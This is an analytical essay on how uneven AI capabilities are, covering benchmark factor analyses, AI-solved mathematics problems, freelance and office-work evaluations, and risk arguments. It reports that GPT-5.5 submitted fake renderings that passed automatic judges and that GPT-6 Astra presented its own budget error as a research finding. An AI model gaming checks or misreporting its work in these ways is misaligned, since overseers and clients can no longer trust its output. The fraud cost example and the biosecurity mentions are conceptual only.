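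Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver works out the missing entry in a three-by-three grid. With text symbols and multiple-choice answers, GPT-5 solved 54%, compared with 43% for a pilot group of nine people. With pictures, GPT-5 solved about 28% and the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, about 49%, while people in an earlier study averaged 81%. So GPT-5 can be near the top of a general ranking and still do far worse than people on a version of the task that people find easier.

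The general factor is strong evidence against the idea that skills vary independently from one model to another. A single model can still be good at some tasks and bad at others, and the general factor doesn't show what made the abilities rise together.

### Size and release date

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, which could produce a general factor even if no single reasoning ability underlies it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks and argued that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters.

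That leaves most of the correlation in place. Kearns's stronger evidence is that a single factor covering 72% of the shared variance split into three main factors, covering 41%, 36% and 14%, in a statistical model that includes size. But Kearns also fitted a version without size, and its three main factors were almost the same, covering 41%, 37% and 14%. The big factor evidently split because the scores were rescaled, which allows for guessing and stretches out differences near the bottom and top of each test. Rescaling can also strengthen the first factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the July 2026 data, that factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Percentages like these shouldn't be relied on much without knowing how they were calculated.

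Hardy and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard as Kearns but found more support for a general factor. Their preferred structure has one factor shared by all the questions, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors barely rose, and the main exception was the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. On this analysis, a bigger model does better on a reasoning benchmark mostly because it is better in general.

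Model size may cause general ability, in which case controlling for size removes part of what we want to study. Size also doesn't help us distinguish retrieval from general reasoning, because a larger network can both store more material and learn better procedures.

Abilities could also rise together over time because developers want each new release to be better at everything their customers and rivals care about. Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in models' scores on the first factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that removing the time trend reduced the first component from 90% to 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between benchmarks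 stayed positive, averaging 0.71. A shared upward trend therefore explains some of the factor but probably not most of it.

Some evidence also suggests that developers can improve one ability without improving the rest. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up with a chat template, a standard format for conversations, were much better at following checkable instructions than their general ability would predict. They seemed to be worse at MuSR, a test of looser reasoning, although that result was less reliable. If training choices can affect abilities separately like this, a strong general factor may appear partly because most developers choose to improve the same things.

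### Similar benchmarks and overlapping skills

Benchmarks also correlate because they resemble each other. In Kearns's data, two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list of objects correlated at 0.93, while a task about sports and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at only 0.11. The ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed lean heavily towards science, mathematics and programming, where developers have put in much effort and answers are easy to check. A different selection might well give a weaker factor.

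Models' scores on the paper's picture puzzles had a correlation of just 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence that skill at the puzzles may be separate from what the benchmarks measure, because with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The paper's other two new tests involve searching boxes for hidden tokens and sorting cards by a changing rule. Taken together, the three tests correlated with the standard benchmarks at 0.86.

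Zhu tested how much a single general score leaves out by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks based on professional or agentic work, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variance, and three factors predicted 81%. With another family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall, the simple average did better than the three factors. A general score predicts much of the variation on benchmarks that leaderboards already include, but it probably doesn't capture everything.

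Even a strong factor across very different tests need not come from one underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical summary and as a cause, and cites an alternative explanation that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. If there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on a random 80 of them, any two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Tests can therefore show almost exactly the average correlation Zhu found without any general ability.

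The 100 skills could be stored procedures, which would fit the retrieval account. Models with larger libraries of procedures would do better on nearly every test, so scores across models would follow a general factor. Models with better general methods of reasoning would produce the same pattern. The factor rules out a version of retrieval in which each benchmark depends on its own separate store of answers, but it is about equally likely under a large shared library and under general reasoning, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

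### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that general ability in this statistical sense peaked and then declined. The first component explained 92% of the variance on five benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as laboratories stopped using the same approach of training ever larger networks and began to add code-specific training, tools and long chains of reasoning.

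Each of those periods contains only seven models. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, in the period that began with OpenAI's o1, but that figure comes from only four models. Krakauer treats the results as provisional. A comparison with randomly shuffled data did not confirm a second factor in any period with enough models to test.

The correlations may also have fallen because several of the benchmarks were approaching their ceilings. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are small and noisy, so correlations drop even if the models haven't specialised. The larger and more recent samples still have a dominant factor, but they include models of very different quality, so we can't use them to determine whether it has weakened among the best models.

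Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models to look for trade-offs hidden by the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that, at a given level of general ability, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

The average correlation of −0.24 left after removing the first component is mostly a result of arithmetic and is not evidence of a trade-off. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, and a model above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. When five remainders have equal variance and sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −1/4, regardless of which models are tested.

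Competition mathematics and graduate science remained positively correlated (+0.59), as did grade-school arithmetic and programming (+0.53), while grade-school arithmetic and graduate science were negatively correlated (−0.80). This still looks like a real difference between models that are relatively good at hard problems and models that are relatively good at routine ones, though 19 is a small number of models to establish it.

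### Local jaggedness

The most useful evidence about unevenness between similar tasks comes from games that no model had seen before. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. One game uses an eight-card deck, lets players look at an opponent's card with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and deducts points for holding kings. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. Because the games were new, the models could not have memorized how to play them, though they could use general knowledge of poker and strategy.

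The team described each game by five properties, such as how many situations can arise in it and how much the best move depends on what happens later. For each model they fitted a smooth surface that predicts its strength at one game from its results on the other 49, on the assumption that games with similar properties should produce similar results. Local jaggedness measures how far the model departs from those predictions:

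local jaggedness = √(variance of the prediction errors − variance expected from luck)

The units are standard deviations of each game's payoff when both sides play at random. Local jaggedness is high when a model does well at one game and badly at a very similar one, but low when it gets steadily worse as games become longer, because that weakness is predictable.

Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged model, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The frontier models tested in April and May 2026 ranged from 0.08 to 0.12. The estimates for three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, are less precise because those models mostly faced one opponent per game.

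Among these games, the stronger models were also more predictable. Part of the reason may be that a model that rarely makes serious mistakes can't be very jagged, however it reasons. The team computed perfect play for 27 of the games, and five frontier models broke even against it. Unlike the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, the measure doesn't compare models with people, and a model could be perfectly predictable across card games but still misread clocks.

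The results also separate general strength from strength at particular games. After allowing for chance, the variation due to particular pairings of model and game was about a third as large as the variation in models' overall strength. This ratio depends heavily on Llama, which lost far more than any other model. Without Llama, it rises to 0.65, with a range of 0.14 to 1.31. So among models of roughly similar quality, which one is better may depend on the game almost as much as on overall strength.

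The ranking nevertheless carried over to new settings. Shadarevian and colleagues built six more games with the same software: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Ten models' pooled results on the six games had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their strength in the original 50. The correlation remained strong after controlling for the models' scores on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. After the team controlled for the five properties, a game's resemblance to two standard forms of poker made no clear difference to how well it reproduced the ranking.

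This is better evidence for a shared ability than correlations between public benchmarks, because contamination can't explain it and the tasks don't all look alike. The models could still be retrieving strategic procedures from a library, but those procedures would have to be general enough to help in both a negotiation and a card game. That would make the retrieval account quite close to the shared-ability account.

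## Open mathematics and ordinary professional work: how training shapes the gap

Whatever ability models share across games and negotiations has taken them much further in some fields than in others. By the end of 2026, one of the widest gaps was between research mathematics and ordinary professional work. AI was settling mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades, but clients and employers would still have rejected most of the professional work it produced on its own.

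### A five-page counterexample

The invariant subspace problem is one of the questions AI settled. A linear operator is a rule that turns vectors into vectors and respects addition and scaling, as rotations and stretches do. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In finitely many dimensions, with complex coordinates, every operator has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only rescales, so the line through that vector is invariant. Mathematicians use invariant subspaces to break complicated operators into simpler pieces.

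The problem is whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. The space ℓ² consists of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Does every bounded operator T on ℓ² have a closed subspace M, other than {0} and the whole space, such that T(M) ⊆ M? "Bounded" means that T stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor, and "closed" means that M contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

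An operator with no eigenvectors can still have an invariant subspace. The shift (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …) has no eigenvectors, but the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace. A counterexample therefore has to rule out every nontrivial closed subspace, including the infinite-dimensional ones.

According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators, which behave somewhat like finite-dimensional ones, always have a nontrivial invariant subspace. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples for other operators in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but needn't have angles between them. The problem remained open for Hilbert spaces such as ℓ², which have both lengths and angles and matter most for physics.

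On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator on ℓ² with no such subspace. The construction starts with finite-dimensional spaces of growing size and nilpotent operators on them, which turn every vector into zero after enough applications. It extends these operators and takes a limit, and the proof then shows that assuming the limit has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. Go Check Yourself reran the formal version in three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it, and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

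Claude had no published answer to recall, and several mathematicians had claimed the opposite. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, then withdrew the proof when a gap appeared. Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper in 2023 claiming the same. A model that repeated the nearest published statement could easily have given the wrong answer.

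However, nine days before it found the proof, Claude had read a helpful construction from an OpenAI result on hyperinvariant subspaces, which are invariant under every operator that commutes with T (gives the same result whether applied before or after T). Ruling those out is easier, since an operator with no hyperinvariant subspaces may still have invariant ones. OpenAI's method separated the blocks of its operator with projections that commute with T. Claude could not reuse that step because the range of such a projection is invariant under T, so it linked copies of a single block through small perturbations instead. This could be described as adapting a known technique, but the problem required that adaptation.

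### Thirty-two problems out of a hundred

The counterexample came near the end of a run of mathematical results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published in August, notes that one of the company's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, and adds ten more results. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

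To measure how quickly open problems are being resolved, djbinder ranked them by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, with 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. The share matters because a program can sometimes find a counterexample by generating candidates and testing them, with little understanding of the subject. But nobody could have found Claude's counterexample, an operator, this way, since checking even one candidate means ruling out infinitely many subspaces.

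Ranking problems by mentions favours those with a large literature, which are the ones models should solve if the retrieval account is right. A fairer test would compare success rates on famous and obscure problems of similar difficulty. Still, mathematicians had the same literature for decades and resolved far fewer of these problems.

The model's performance in open mathematics also looks less even when its failures are included. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of those the model tried. Most of the rest are special cases.

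### Known techniques and a lot of search

A defender of the retrieval account can accept that no model looked up these answers, and argue that models recombine known techniques on an enormous scale while automatic checks discard the failures. This fits well with Kambhampati's division of labour, in which a model generates ideas and a separate program verifies them.

Some of the best evidence that AI reuses known tricks in open mathematics comes from the mathematician Roman Sauer. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as problems can be. He called the solutions "deeply creative", but he also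 repeated the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is right, the model's reuse of known tricks doesn't distinguish it from mathematicians like Sauer.

Experts disagree about how original the October results are. One result proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues rate its originality low, with a question mark, because its main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. By contrast, Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that all 372 papers contain "clever new ideas". He also reports the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, that OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction.

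The searches were smaller than "massive" suggests. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The zeta-function result did not come from this standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

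Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and each attempt at the whole proof takes 1,000 tokens. A budget of 20 million tokens then allows 20,000 attempts. A model that picked at random from ten techniques at every step would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. To expect one success in 20,000, it would have to pick the right technique about 61% of the time, since 0.61²⁰ is roughly 1/20,000. Real proofs don't divide into steps this neatly, but recombining techniques at random clearly isn't enough.

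Automatic checks along the way would reduce the number of attempts, though probably by less than one might hope. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones, but not that it is useful, and any set of assumptions has endless true consequences that don't help with the proof. The model mostly has to judge for itself which steps are useful. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

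If models recombine techniques, they must also recognise which ones suit an unsolved problem and adapt those that don't quite fit. A retrieval account that includes those skills no longer predicts that models will fail on problems with unknown answers. It can still predict failure where no stored technique comes close, but the 2026 results reveal little about where that limit is. Those results are strong evidence that models aren't just recalling answers, and moderate evidence that they aren't just applying narrow procedures. They don't rule out a very large library of procedures combined with a good sense of which to use.

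### From consultants to freelancers

Professional work has a longer record of uneven results. In the 2023 experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name, Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some of the consultants did 18 tasks about developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI, and graders scored their work more than 40% higher.

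The remaining consultants received a business case with a spreadsheet that was misleading unless they also used details from interviews. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4. The team had chosen this case because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the result is evidence that people accept bad advice from a usually helpful model, but we can't infer from it how common such cases are. The study also tested people working with an old model rather than a model working alone.

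The Remote Labor Index does test models alone. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the index from 240 real projects by 358 freelancers. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

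| Date | Best result | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which also gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a rise of this size.

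But better models may not be the whole explanation. In the July round, the agents worked in a loop with a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. It completed only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

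Compared with people, AI is stronger in mathematics than in freelance work, even though its raw success rate is lower there. OpenAI's model fully solved 6% of the open problems it tried, none of which people had solved, while Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on 41% of the freelance projects, all of which professionals had already completed. Fable 5.2 falls short of specialists on most projects, but it has a far wider range than any one person, since no single freelancer could do good work in all 23 fields.

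### Work inside one office

The research group Epoch AI avoids some of this difficulty by testing models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The team would have rejected or revised all of the work behind these scores.

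Models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

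The average may overstate the remaining weakness, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 was good enough to take it over, and keeping the task would have raised Fable's score. Newer models still haven't closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard.

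Ethan Mollick's trials give a better idea of what the remaining gaps look like. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) started by asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

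Fable was asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments were planning. To write the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped before the business launched, so the trial tested planning and preparation but not whether Fable could run a company.

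Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result and thought people would have needed months to make it. But the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When the model explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poem. It fixed each problem within minutes once told, but didn't identify any of them on its own. Mollick wasn't sure how much of this came from a weakness in the model and how much from a difference in taste or a vague request.

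A failure to notice one's own mistakes also explains Astra's confusion over the token budget. Toner recounts a similar case from a year earlier, when Gemini was selling merchandise online and blamed a broken website for problems caused by its own inaccurate clicking. A few anecdotes can't establish a general weakness, but they suggest one reason mathematics is different. A proof checker catches an invalid step even if the model would have missed it, but automatic tests don't catch a dull website.

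### Rewards that a machine can check

The main explanation for this gap is that developers can train some skills much more intensively than others, because reinforcement learning depends on telling good attempts from bad ones. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem are good, a perfect checker accepts those 10, and training strengthens only them. A judge that also accepts 5% of the bad attempts passes about 50 of them, so about five-sixths of the work that training rewards is bad. Good attempts are rarer on harder tasks, so the judge has to be more accurate.

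The Remote Labor Index shows how far AI judges are from that standard. Automatic judges calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly 3 and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5, so people must have rejected most of the projects these judges passed. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings for a 3D-modelling job, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Human judges are more accurate but far too slow and expensive to grade millions of attempts.

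Toner's examples of tasks that are hard to score include business strategy, where it may take years to find out what worked, and choosing summer camps for several children, which isn't intellectually deep but involves dates, friends, reviews and preferences.

### Tasks that a computer can simulate

Training also depends on having somewhere to practise. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) borrows the idea of a sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, gathering years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the skill worked on the real robot without changes. Simulation works much less well for hammering a nail, because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts and slips in the hand. A robot may learn a grip that works only because the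 simulation gets the friction slightly wrong.

Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking. A programming language follows exact rules, so code that works in training will usually work elsewhere, and Lean applies similarly exact rules to proofs. Most office work is more like hammering, because it involves other people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well.

A task can be easy to verify but hard to simulate, or the other way around. Anyone can check the salary that a negotiation produces, but practice requires an opponent who behaves like a real employer. If another model plays the employer, the model being trained may learn arguments that work only on models. Writing a poem requires no simulated world, but there is no reliable way to grade the result automatically.

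This distinction helps explain the fast rise on the Remote Labor Index. Each project comes with a written brief and a set of files, and the agent never has to persuade a colleague or calm an angry client. In Lee's terms, this makes freelance commissions unusually easy to practise, even in architecture and animation, where automatic judges do badly and verifiability alone would lead us to expect slow progress. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would do in a whole job. It would help to know whether progress was fastest in the fields with the most checkable results, such as data analysis and web development.

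### Causes outside training

Toner describes other sources of jaggedness that depend more on where people use a model than on how developers train it. One is whether the relevant context fits into a prompt. A codebase is already text, so a user can give it to the model. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague works with several awkward computer systems and partly outdated documents, and has to know which person to ask for an exception. A model that fails at this job may just lack the information, as a brilliant new employee would on the first day.

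Adversaries also contribute to the gap. A scientist who uses AI for research wants it to succeed, and proving a theorem involves no opponent. A customer-service agent or a military system must deal with people who try to mislead it. The same model can therefore be dependable in one setting and unsafe in another, even if it reasons equally well in both.

Physical work causes trouble for AI even in jobs that seem purely intellectual. Some materials research suits robots because a machine can mix powders or liquids and measure the results. But Toner's husband, a chemist, has to build parts, find out why they don't fit and improvise, in one case by taping a takeaway container to the equipment. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, so giving the advice is a remote, cognitive task, but the colleague would draw on decades of handling equipment, which a model has never done.

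### Does uneven training favour either account?

Uneven training by itself is very weak evidence about whether a model relies on retrieval or general reasoning. Rewards for correct proofs could teach a model more procedures, better general methods, or both. In each case, the model would be strongest where developers had good checkers and simulations.

This training account makes different predictions from a simple retrieval account, in which performance depends only on how densely the training data covers a topic. People have written an enormous amount about poetry and business, so on the retrieval account models should be excellent at both. If checkable practice matters more, they should do better on new but checkable problems than on familiar subjects that require taste. The new card games that Shadarevian and colleagues generated had clear winners and no literature, and frontier models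 played many of them well. Fable 5.2 got an undocumented keyboard working at once but misjudged a literature course twice. These examples favour the training account, but nobody has matched the tasks for difficulty, and Fable's business plan was good despite the lack of an automatic check.

### What transfer would show

A more direct test would be whether practice on checkable tasks improves performance on uncheckable ones. A researcher could take two copies of the same pretrained model, train one on mathematics with automatic rewards, and give the other an equal amount of ordinary text prediction. Experts who didn't know which copy had produced which answer would then judge both on work such as business planning or literary analysis. The quantity of interest is:

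transfer = gain on uncheckable tasks / gain on checkable tasks

Each gain is the difference between the two copies' scores, in standard deviations of human performance. If mathematical training raised mathematics by 2 standard deviations and business planning by 0.2, transfer would be 0.2/2, or 0.1. Transfer should be substantial under the general-reasoning account, at least for tasks that depend on reasoning, but close to zero if the model learned only mathematical procedures.

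A model that improves at business planning might not have better judgment, because planning includes arithmetic and the model might have improved only at the checkable parts. Low transfer could also mean that the model reasons well but doesn't know what the judges like. Researchers could reduce that problem by supplying examples of good work, as Epoch did with its graphics. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart suggests that missing information isn't always the cause of poor work.

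Existing results from professional work can't replace this experiment. In the Epoch tests, models do better on defined tasks than on open-ended ones, but that gap doesn't measure transfer, because a skill can transfer fully without closing a gap that was there at the start. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose during the same months as the breakthroughs in mathematics. That is consistent with strong transfer, but equally consistent with developers training their models directly on professional tasks, or with better agent software causing much of the rise.

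Mathematics itself may offer a small example of skill extending beyond what was checked in training. If OpenAI's model learned to prove theorems mainly from automatic checks, it evidently also learned to write some proofs that had no complete formal version. That is a short step, since the standard of correctness is the same. Learning to choose problems would be a longer step. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 questions, so its results don't show whether the same training taught the model to recognise which questions are worth asking.

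## Whether retrieval would make dangerous AI distant

An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but produces dull websites may not seem very threatening. Toner suspects that many people who expect AI to stay jagged also assume that progress will be slow or uneventful. When this view rests on the retrieval account, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The competence of AI models is jagged.
2. Jaggedness shows that models mainly retrieve and recombine material from their training.
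3. A system that does this can't produce new solutions.
4. A catastrophe would require new solutions in many domains.
5. So dangerous AI is distant.

Premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is weak because a general reasoner with uneven training would also have uneven abilities. The argument also relies on the unstated premise that future models will have the same limits. GPT-4's near-total failure on disguised planning puzzles, for example, did not carry over to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a correct account of how today's models work might therefore be weak evidence of how far away danger is.

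### Can retrieval produce new solutions?

Premises 2 and 3 are hard to defend together because they are plausible under different meanings of "retrieval". If retrieval means recalling answers, premise 3 is true, but the open problems that AI solved in 2026 are strong evidence against premise 2. If retrieval means recalling procedures and combining them, premise 2 is plausible, but the same solutions are evidence against premise 3, since combining known techniques would have produced new proofs.

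A defender could reply that mathematics is a special case because a model can check its steps, and that models can't invent things in messier fields. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this for Epoch AI. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither AI had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying older methods.

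These results fit premise 3 quite well. But Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training, and neither matched its results. If coming up with the idea had been the only obstacle, models that already knew it should have succeeded. These models evidently also have trouble carrying out long research projects, as either a retriever or a reasoner could. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

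### Harm from known methods

Premise 4 makes two claims, that a catastrophe needs new solutions and that it needs them in many domains. The first is doubtful because cost often limits harm more than knowledge does. Suppose a familiar fraud takes a skilled person two hours per target, at $50 an hour, and works on one target in 500. Each success costs $50,000 in labor, so the fraud is profitable only against rich victims. If a model can do the same work for 50 cents per target, each success costs $250. Even with a model half as convincing as the person, each success would cost $500, and the fraud would require no new solution.

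One fraud isn't a catastrophe, but some attacks become catastrophic when someone can launch thousands of them at once. Some known methods could also do enormous damage in a single use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Someone trying to spread a known disease wouldn't have to discover anything, although they would need materials and considerable practical skill.

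The best argument for premise 4 is that defenses already exist against known methods. Banks recognize old frauds and software companies repair known flaws, so a new method has an advantage. But defenses take time and money, and attackers can look for targets that don't have them yet. Toner argues that defenders could wait for AI to become good at biodefense or cyberdefense if it improved evenly, but that with jagged progress those skills may lag behind the skills attackers need. She therefore wants people to push hard on defensive uses now.

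Many harmful plans require skills from several domains, but the model doesn't need to have all of them. Toner expects "centaurs", combinations of people and AI, to stay important for quite a long time because people can make up for what AI does badly. She is mainly discussing ordinary work, but criminals can make up for AI's weaknesses in the same way.

A narrower argument survives these objections. A model that can't plan, or can't tell when its plan has gone wrong, will probably fail at a long and complicated attack if nobody helps it, whether or not it relies on retrieval.

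### The argument that spikes bring danger early

Jaggedness can also support the opposite conclusion:

1. Models have some abilities far above the human level.
2. Some of these spikes are, or soon will be, dangerous capabilities.
3. One dangerous capability is enough for a catastrophe.
4. So danger will arrive well before AI is generally competent.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first, since a model could be superhuman at group theory and harmless. Whether it holds depends on what developers train models to do. Easy practice and automatic checks helped models with mathematics. Both are also available for finding flaws in software, because a program can test whether an attack on another program worked. They are much less available for hands-on laboratory work, so the second premise is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

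The third premise is too strong for many harms. Morris and colleagues think a model probably needs some minimum of memory or planning to have much impact, even if it is very good at mathematical reasoning. They also point out that planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system takes a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field.

A weaker version of both arguments is right. A jagged model must be better at some things and worse at others than a smooth model of the same average ability. Jaggedness should therefore bring forward harms that require one very strong ability, and delay harms that require a model working alone to have several abilities.

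### One ability or several

Suppose a harmful plan requires a score of at least 6 out of 10 in technical skill, planning and persuasion. A model can carry it out alone if it scores 6 or higher in all three. If the model works with a person, then for each ability, at least one of them must score 6 or higher. The person scores 3 in technical skill, 6 in planning and 7 in persuasion, so they can't carry out the plan without help.

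| Model | Technical skill | Planning | Persuasion | Average | Succeeds alone | Succeeds with this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 | No | Yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7.7 | No | Yes |
| D | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.7 | No | No |

Model A fails alone but has the technical skill that the person lacks, while Model B succeeds alone without a spike. Neither the average nor the highest score ranks these risks correctly. C beats B on both and still fails alone, while D has a higher average than A and a higher peak than B but can't help this person succeed. We can use the lowest score to identify which models can act alone, but not which are dangerous with help, since D's lowest score is 5 and A's is only 2.

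The ranking also depends on the harm and the helper. If a harm requires only level 8 technical skill, A and C can cause it but B can't. If the helper has 7 in technical skill, 3 in planning and 7 in persuasion, B is useful to them but A isn't. A smooth model can help a wider range of people with a moderately difficult plan, while a jagged one may be the only model that can help with a very hard step.

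Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, uses a similar model to study the economic benefits of AI. Each task goes to whichever is better at it, the person or the AI, and total output is the product of the results:

output = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is the person's skill at task i and aᵢ is the AI's. If these skills are probabilities of success, the product is the probability that the whole plan works. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of ten steps, but 10% of the time at an eleventh. Alone, it completes the plan about 9% of the time. If a person takes over the eleventh step and succeeds 90% of the time, the plan works about 81% of the time.

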